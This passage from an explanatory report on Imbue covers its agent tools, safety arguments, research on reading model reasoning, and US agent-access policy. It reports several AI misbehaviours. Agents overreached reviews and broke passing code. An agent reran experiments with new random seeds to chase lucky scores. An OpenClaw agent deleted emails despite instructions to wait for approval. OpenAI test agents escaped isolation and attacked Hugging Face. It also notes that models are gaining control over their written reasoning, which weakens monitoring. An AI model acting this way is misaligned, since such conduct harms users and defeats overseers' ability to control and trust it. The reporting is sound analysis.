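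Some reviews helped: in one task the first solution passed 22 of 23 tests, and every agent that worked from the review passed all 23. Imbue also had Vet review 15 solutions that already passed every test. Vet flagged issues in eight, mostly requests for more tests, and one of the 15 solutions broke when the next agent acted on the review.

The damage came from agents that did more than the review asked. Imbue used two models for fixes. Claude Sonnet, the weaker one, changed an average of 46 lines when it got a full review and 19 when it got a summary. Claude Opus changed 11 with the full review and 9 with the summary. In the worst case, a full review led Sonnet to restructure eight files, and the number of passing tests fell from 16 out of 17 to 8. With only the summary, it changed four lines and the number of passing tests stayed the same. Imbue found that telling the agent to fix an issue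 only when it was confident prevented the worst failures.

This result is useful to anyone who lets agents act on reviews automatically, although it comes from a few tasks in two projects. It is less informative about Vet, because the stages shared no conversation and so the experiment apparently left out the feature that distinguishes Vet from other reviewers. Imbue also points out that benchmark tests miss some real improvements. In one case, Vet noticed that a program repeated its setup work on every call, but fixing this did not change the score. No independent test of Vet or Sculptor appears to have been published.

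### mngr and Latchkey

mngr is a command-line tool for running anything from one agent to several hundred. Imbue's *Usefully run hundreds of Claudes in parallel with mngr* (2026) explains that it runs each agent in tmux, a long-established program that keeps a terminal session going after the user disconnects. The user can list the agents, see which ones are waiting for an answer and open any of them to find out what went wrong. Remote machines shut down when their agents are idle, and mngr saves their state so that the work can resume.

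Imbue used mngr to test its own tutorial. *A case study in testing with 100+ of Claude agents in parallel* (2026) describes how Imbue split a script into blocks of commands, turned each block into one or more tests, assigned an agent to run, debug and improve each test, and finally combined the results. Hundreds of changes would overwhelm a reviewer, so adding agents makes their code harder to check unless someone groups the changes sensibly.

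Imbue's *mngr* runs an agent in a container only if the user chooses one, although the product page says that each agent gets its own container and that any damage stops there. By default, an agent on the user's own machine gets a worktree, as in Sculptor, and one extra option puts it in Docker. The user can also block a container's internet access or limit it to approved addresses, which helps guard against leaked secrets.

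An agent that handles email needs access to the email account, and running it in a container doesn't remove the risk this creates. Latchkey keeps the credentials outside the agent's environment and lets the user set narrower permissions. Imbue's *Your personal digital HQ* uses the example of Gmail, whose own permissions are so broad that an agent that only needs to label messages may also get the right to delete them all. With narrower permissions, a confused agent can still mislabel messages but can't delete them.

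### Catalyst and the return to reasoning

With Catalyst, the July 2026 research tool, Imbue extended its concern with checking to experiments. Catalyst's threefold improvement over a standard agent comes from a task in which the agent can rewrite a script that trains a small language model for five minutes on one chip. The score measures how well the model predicts unfamiliar text, and lower is better. Catalyst reached 0.9361 after 340 experiments and was still improving when Imbue stopped it. That score is from one run, while the standard agent's is an average of three runs by another company.

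Imbue also ran the same model, Claude Opus 4.8, with Catalyst's main mechanism switched off, and it did much worse. The agent decided it had run out of ideas and began repeating the same setup with different random numbers to try to get a lucky score.

The full version keeps several competing interpretations of the experiments, each with its own plan. Agents propose experiments based on different interpretations, and Catalyst runs the most promising and shares the results with some of the other interpretations. Every tenth round, some interpretations are split into competing ones, and each updated or new interpretation must come with a solution. Interpretations with better solutions and more original plans get more attention in later rounds.

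This is close to what Imbue meant by reasoning in 2023, when it wanted agents to drop bad hypotheses and change course. It had planned to train that ability into its own models, but here some of it comes from software built around other companies' models. A related method had already doubled or tripled cheap models' scores on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles. Imbue's *Beating ARC-AGI-2 with Code Evolution* (2026) reports 34% with an open-weight model, a record for such models at the time, and 95% with Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro.

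Catalyst can also look for explanations, which are harder to score. Imbue's *Autonomous theory discovery* (2026) describes asking it why units in a small neural network move in groups during training. Runs with three models found the right mechanism within five rounds, but a run with a weaker model did not. Imbue's researchers had already worked out the answer with Catalyst's help, so they could tell whether a run had found it. They warn that invented results and cheating on the measure remain unsolved, and strongly advise against submitting Catalyst's output for publication.

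### Software for people who don't write code

Imbue's homepage in November 2026 showed three products, Studio, Bouncer and Cloud in a Bottle, none of which was a tool for reviewing code. But in late November the company's page on PyPI, the main public index of Python software, still listed its developer tools Vet and mngr, along with more than thirty add-ons for mngr.

Cloud in a Bottle lets people host their own apps on a Linux server, each in a container, with a dashboard to manage them. Imbue also sells a managed version, which is a more obvious source of income than its free coding tools.

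Imbue has published little about how Studio works. Studio may be a successor to a product that Imbue called Minds in August and Mind in September, although the homepage does not connect them. Imbue offered a test version of *Minds* for recent Macs. The user describes an app, such as an email reader with a particular layout, and an agent builds it on a Linux machine that belongs to that user. Latchkey controls the agent's access to accounts. Qiu reported that an email tool she made this way had cut her inbox from 3,700 messages to 40. Most of the other named testimonials also appear to come from Imbue's staff. The product ran on Claude, although Imbue was working on support for open models.

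## Safety and human agency: what Imbue argues

Imbue has given two reasons why people should be able to inspect and change their agents. In 2022 and 2023 it wrote mostly about safety, arguing that engineers should understand how an AI system works before anyone relies on it, and that an agent should reason in words so that people can read its plans. Since 2025 it has written mostly about power, particularly whose interests an agent serves. Addressing one concern does not address the other, because even an agent with perfectly readable plans can serve an advertiser's interests, and one that its user fully controls can delete the wrong files.

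### Safety by design

In *Our approach to safety*, online by June 2023, Imbue compared AI with bridges, planes, chemical plants and nuclear reactors. These are complicated but very safe, because engineers design them for safety from the start and understand the principles behind every component. Nobody has that understanding of deep learning, the training of the many-layered neural networks behind today's language models. Imbue therefore wanted better theory, and it wanted agents that were "interpretable by construction", so that researchers could see the agents' goals, plans and the likely side effects of their actions.

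Another safeguard at the company's launch was that it did not intend the abilities of agents in Avalon to transfer to the real world. In a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Generally Intelligent explained that academic labs could use Avalon to study how agents generalize without needing very large models. The company gave up that safeguard when it moved to language models, whose abilities are useful in the real world and can do harm there. Its safety case then depended mainly on theory and readable reasoning. In its safety statement, last updated in June 2026, Imbue still promises more detail "over the coming months".

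### The 2022 experiment on ethical judgment

The company itself produced some of the best evidence on whether readable reasoning makes a model safe. In *Despite "super-human" performance, current LLMs are unsuited for decisions about ethics*, Albrecht, Kitanidis and Fetterman (2022) asked GPT-3 whether the actions in short scenarios were wrong. The scenarios came from ETHICS, one of the datasets Imbue later used to evaluate its 70B model.

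The usual method was to show the model 32 randomly chosen scenarios with their answers and then ask about a new one. Albrecht and colleagues instead favored examples that shared important words with the new scenario, and asked again when the model was uncertain. This raised accuracy from 92.5% to 94.5%, slightly above the 93.7% of human annotators. But accuracy meant agreement with the dataset's answers, and 44% of the human errors came from different assumptions about the scenario, while others came from cultural differences or misclicks, so the small lead over people was poor evidence of better moral judgment.

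More than half of the model's errors were on scenarios where every annotator agreed with the dataset. For example, it classified packing a dog in a suitcase as acceptable. It correctly classified ignoring friends' warnings about driving drunk as wrong, but its answer changed when the scenario was reworded to say that the driver went home "extremely slowly and carefully". Albrecht and colleagues wrote most of these rewordings in minutes and checked with people that the right answer had stayed the same. On some scenarios, larger versions of GPT-3 gave the wrong answer with more confidence than smaller ones.

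In preliminary experiments, asking the model to explain itself did not improve its accuracy, and it often invented facts that weren't in the scenario. When the researchers supplied a wrong answer and then asked for the reasons, it produced alarming justifications. This is awkward for Imbue, which wanted to make agents safe by having them think in words, because it means a model can write a fluent explanation that has nothing to do with how it reached its answer. The test doesn't show how often this happens, though, since the researchers deliberately set up the worst case and GPT-3 was not a reasoning model in the modern sense.

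Albrecht and colleagues concluded that anyone who wants to deploy a system for such decisions has to prove it is safe, and that a low average error rate is not proof. Definitive proof would probably require a theory of how the model's operations correspond to human reasoning. Adversarial testing by a motivated outsider would be weaker evidence.

The specific failures soon became dated. In *The state of LLM ethical decision-making*, Albrecht, Kitanidis and colleagues reported that GPT-4 got most of the reworded scenarios right, though it classified poking someone one inch to the right of the bridge of the nose, where the eye is, as safe. They could not tell whether the improvement came from better reasoning, fine-tuning or something else, so they advised against handing moral decisions to LLMs yet. The broader worry about average scores has lasted longer. In *ProMoral-Bench* (2026), Llama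 3.3 70B scored 91% on ETHICS but no more than 52% on a contrast version of the test. Its lowest score there, 23%, is well below chance for a yes-or-no question, so the two versions may use different scoring.

### Can there be a theory of deep learning?

Imbue still supports research on theory, mainly through its researcher Jamie Simon, who was already a research fellow there as a doctoral student at UC Berkeley (Imbue, *Jamie Simon, UC Berkeley*, 2023). In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) argue that scattered results are starting to form a science they call "learning mechanics", which would predict how a network changes during training roughly as physics predicts how objects move.

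One of their five lines of evidence is that networks become much easier to analyze when treated as infinitely wide. This analysis led to µP, a rule for adjusting a model's settings as it gets wider, so that settings tuned on a small model also work on a large one. A good theory could reduce the need for many of the small trial runs that Imbue's CARBS relies on. Other evidence includes simplified networks whose training can be calculated exactly, and scaling laws, which relate a model's average performance to its size and training data.

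Simon and colleagues admit that current understanding "remains primitive" and that theory has little influence on everyday practice. Most people in the field are more pessimistic. *Quick Paper Review*, a response to their work, describes pessimism among AI developers and academics, and says nearly all independent safety researchers gave up on such a theory long ago.

Even if learning mechanics succeeds, it may not provide the kind of safety Imbue wanted. Simon and colleagues put more emphasis on predicting average behavior accurately than on guarantees about the worst case. The 2022 experiment showed why averages are not enough, since a theory could predict a model's error rate precisely without revealing which rewording will make it approve of drunk driving. They argue that learning mechanics would put mechanistic interpretability, the study of the specific structures inside a trained model,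 on firmer foundations and help regulators describe what they are regulating. This is plausible, but it would provide far less assurance than an engineer can give about a bridge.

Imbue now also has a political reason to support the work. In a 2026 blog post with the same title as the paper, *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, it predicted that better engineering would make deep learning systems "easier to build openly, harder to monopolize". That could happen if theory reduces the cost of trial and error. But large labs can use published theory too, and they have far more computing power.

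### Reading an agent's reasoning

In 2023 Imbue told a US government agency that it was building agents that "think in language and are inspectable by design". Many safety researchers later took up a similar idea. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) argued that a model's written reasoning gives developers a chance to notice when it intends to misbehave. It also warned that monitoring misses some misbehavior and that this chance may be fragile.

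By late 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests leading models before release, had reported that several of the properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems were declining (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026). The technical report behind that post, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026) by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, adds that some were declining faster than the institute had expected.

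OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) helps explain why. OpenAI measured how well models solve problems without writing out their reasoning, and how well they control what their written reasoning contains. Better pre-training makes models better at solving problems without written reasoning, while reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can increase their control over their written reasoning. These abilities are imperfect measures of how easy a model is to monitor, but OpenAI expects monitoring to get harder as models become more intelligent.

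So an agent that reasons in language is not always inspectable, and models can become less inspectable as they improve. Imbue can do little about this, because its tools run on other companies' models. It does not appear to have responded directly to the new findings, but some of its recent tools depend less on the agent's honesty. Vet compares what an agent wrote with the code it produced, and Latchkey can stop an agent from deleting emails regardless of its stated reasoning. Controls like these are probably a better basis for trust than readable plans alone.

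Readable plans also don't protect other people from the user. Someone who wants to flood a shop with fake reviews can read the agent's plan and approve it. Imbue recognized in 2023 that AI would make malicious tasks easier, and its answer was to keep unsafe systems off the market. Qiu's 2025 essay suggests that people could run their own agents to filter out spam and scams, and that the law should protect them from other people's agents. Filters may work for unwanted messages, but they offer much less protection to someone whose employer or bank has been hacked.

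### Who controls the agent

Qiu sees the central problem with AI as how it shifts power. She argues that software gives power to whoever builds and owns it, and that AI makes software much more powerful. Social media companies already use recommendation algorithms to hold people's attention in ways they resent. An agent could do more damage, because it makes decisions for its user and knows more about them. Its builder might have it favor sponsored products, collect private data to sell, or play on the user's emotions. Qiu concludes that people need to be able to make, change and control their own agents.

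She thinks this would help even people who never build anything, because platforms would have to treat users better if they could easily leave for software of their own. Her examples of such software include an agent that follows local ballot measures, an app that protects her grandmother from scam calls in Chinese, and a Twitter feed optimized for thoughtful topics. Bouncer, Imbue's filter for X, is a modest step toward that kind of feed.

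The worry about incentives is well founded. *Designing Loyalty*, a Stanford policy brief by Genasci Smith, Wu and King (2026), uses Amazon's shopping agent as an example. Amazon has an incentive to keep customers in its app and to recommend its advertising partners' products, and it does not tell customers how the agent weighs those products against the alternatives. Amazon therefore has a conflict of interest, although the brief does not measure how often this affects what the agent recommends.

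Qiu's conclusion is harder to establish than her premises. Genasci Smith and colleagues see the same problem but propose a duty of loyalty, which would legally require companies to put users' interests first. Duties like this are part of why people can trust doctors and lawyers without training in medicine or law. Qiu also wants new laws, so they differ partly in emphasis. The case for building your own agent is strongest if regulators can't tell whether a company's agent serves its users' interests, but it also requires that people can tell whether their own agent is working properly.

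People can choose and run an agent themselves and still not control what it does, as happened with OpenClaw, an open-source agent released in November 2025. According to Genasci Smith and colleagues, it had no safety or security guardrails by design and quickly became popular. The Chinese authorities restricted its use in banks, government agencies and state-owned companies, citing malicious plugins and hidden instructions that could trick the agent into leaking data. In February 2026 an AI security researcher at Meta reported that her OpenClaw agent had deleted emails after she told it to only recommend deletions and wait for her approval. She had chosen and run the agent herself, and she knew far more about security than most users.

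Closed, centrally controlled systems can fail too. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from a supposedly isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. About 700 agents took part, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). But the incident doesn't make it any safer to give everyone a powerful agent. It mainly strengthens the case for good containment, which is harder for an individual to set up than for a company.

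Another problem is that Imbue's own product, Sculptor, normally requires a paid plan for Anthropic's Claude, although anyone can change Sculptor's source code. Anthropic decides what the model costs, what it refuses to do and when to withdraw it. By Qiu's reasoning, this gives Anthropic much of the power, since it builds and owns the model. Sculptor gives users control over the workspace and lets them check the results, which is useful but falls well short of controlling the agent. Good support for open models would give users more of that control.

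### Prove it is safe, but without a license

Imbue's early policy position was strict. In *Our submission to the NTIA's AI accountability RFC*, its 2023 comment to the US telecommunications agency, the company argued that developers should have to prove their systems safe before releasing them and, above certain levels of capability or use, open them to government or outside evaluators. It warned that disclosure without consequences can be a "decoy". It also argued that regulators should be able to shut down systems that break the rules, because companies can treat fines as a cost of doing business.

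Imbue opposed licensing AI systems or creating a new federal AI agency "at this stage". It argued that licenses would favor established companies and could make systems look safer than anyone could verify. A new agency, it said, might clash with existing ones and come under the industry's influence. Imbue preferred to strengthen existing agencies and enforce existing laws, such as those against deceptive business practices.

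These positions are hard to combine. If a developer must prove that a system is safe before release, someone has to decide whether the proof is good enough, and that decision works much like a license. Imbue's doubts about licenses also apply to the proof, because if nobody understands the technology well enough to certify it, a developer can't prove much about it either. The rule would probably keep most leading models off the market if applied strictly, including the ones Imbue's products use, and would let developers approve their own systems if applied loosely. Imbue also had a commercial interest in avoiding licenses, since it was a small developer planning to train large models.

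The same comment warned governments not to "defer to industry on AI policy". In autumn 2025 Imbue joined Anthropic, Intuit and four other companies in launching the Agentic Futures Initiative, an industry group that aims to shape policy on agents. Matt Boulos, Imbue's head of policy, presented the group as a way to bring builders and policymakers together. In *A Healthy Ecosystem for AI Agents* (2025) he connected it with Imbue's support for open agents, but did not name a law the group would back.

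Joining the group doesn't strictly contradict the 2023 warning, which was about governments giving companies too much influence. Imbue was already a company trying to influence policy when it wrote the comment. But the warning applies to the group too, and Anthropic is both Imbue's main supplier and the maker of a rival coding agent. A better test of Imbue's consistency would be whether the group supports rules that would burden its own members, such as outside evaluation or the power to shut systems down.

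### A right of access for agents

Boulos's main policy proposal concerns access to other companies' services. An agent needs this access to compare prices or filter a feed, but those companies can refuse it. In an interview for AEI's *What Does Agentic AI Mean for Interoperability, User Freedom, and Privacy?* (2025), he gave the example of Glean, which lets a company's employees search all their work systems at once. Salesforce's terms prevented Glean from indexing data held in Salesforce, while Salesforce negotiated access to other platforms for its own products. Boulos doubted that large platforms would grant such access without regulation, because they have no real incentive to.

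Boulos (2025), in *Digital Freedom Depends on Access Rights*, argues that existing law can't stop platforms from blocking outside software. Antitrust law deals with monopolies, but this blocking is common across the whole industry. Discrimination law protects particular groups, but the platforms shut out nearly everyone's agents. He therefore wants a specific legal right for people to access their own data and the services they depend on with whatever software they choose. This would reduce privacy somewhat. In the interview he accepted that people will tell a useful agent more and more about themselves, and that this leads toward a world like WeChat's, the Chinese app that combines many services and exposes its users to surveillance.

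Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, released a draft law in June 2026 that shows what such a right might involve. His *AI AGENT Act of 2026* would apply to online platforms with more than 50 million US customers or subscribers. For someone who wants an agent to shop on a large retail site, it would work roughly like this:

1. The agent's provider registers with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency.
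2. The shopper authorizes the agent for a limited purpose, through an interface that the retailer has to maintain, and can withdraw permission at any time.
3. The agent can do what the shopper could do on the site, and no more.
4. It must keep a record of its actions, follow the shopper's instructions and reasonable expectations, and never benefit at the shopper's expense. It can't use the shopper's data for advertising. No contract can waive these duties.
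5. The retailer may charge reasonable fees for heavy use and reject agents that fail its security standards, but it must report each rejection to the FTC, and the provider can appeal.

The agent's duties are to its user, but the draft also gives other people some protection. It lets a platform block an agent that repeatedly facilitates fraud or other malicious activity.

Warner formally introduced the bill on July 21, the day OpenAI disclosed its agents' part in the Hugging Face attack. It went to the Senate Commerce Committee. Davis Wright Tremaine points out that the bill does not settle who pays when an agent makes a mistake. If a user asks for "a good hotel in New York" and the agent books one that costs far more than expected, the user, the hotel, the booking site or the agent's provider could bear the loss. Sellers may also learn to write pages that manipulate agents.

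The duty of loyalty is probably the hardest part to enforce. Goodman (2026), a Rutgers law professor and lead author of the NTIA's 2024 report on AI accountability, argues in *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation* that the technology to check it does not exist yet. An agent can log that it bought a particular pair of shoes, and the draft requires only that kind of record. An investigator would also need to know whether the agent chose them for the customer or for a commission, and its written reasoning is not a reliable guide to that. An honest misunderstanding of what the customer wanted could look just like favoritism. Goodman also doubts that the FTC can act independently now that the Supreme Court has upheld the president's power to fire its commissioners.

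Imbue does not appear to have published a view on the bill. Boulos had supported Warner's earlier ACCESS Act, which would let people use outside software to manage their data on large platforms, and the new bill goes further in the direction he wants. But the June draft's definition of a provider fits badly with Qiu's vision because it includes people who run an agent only for their own use. Someone who built a shopping agent at home would have to register with the FTC before using the new interface. The FTC could let people register by vouching for themselves, which might reduce registration to a short form, but the home builder would still have to take reasonable measures to make the agent meet the same duties as a company's.
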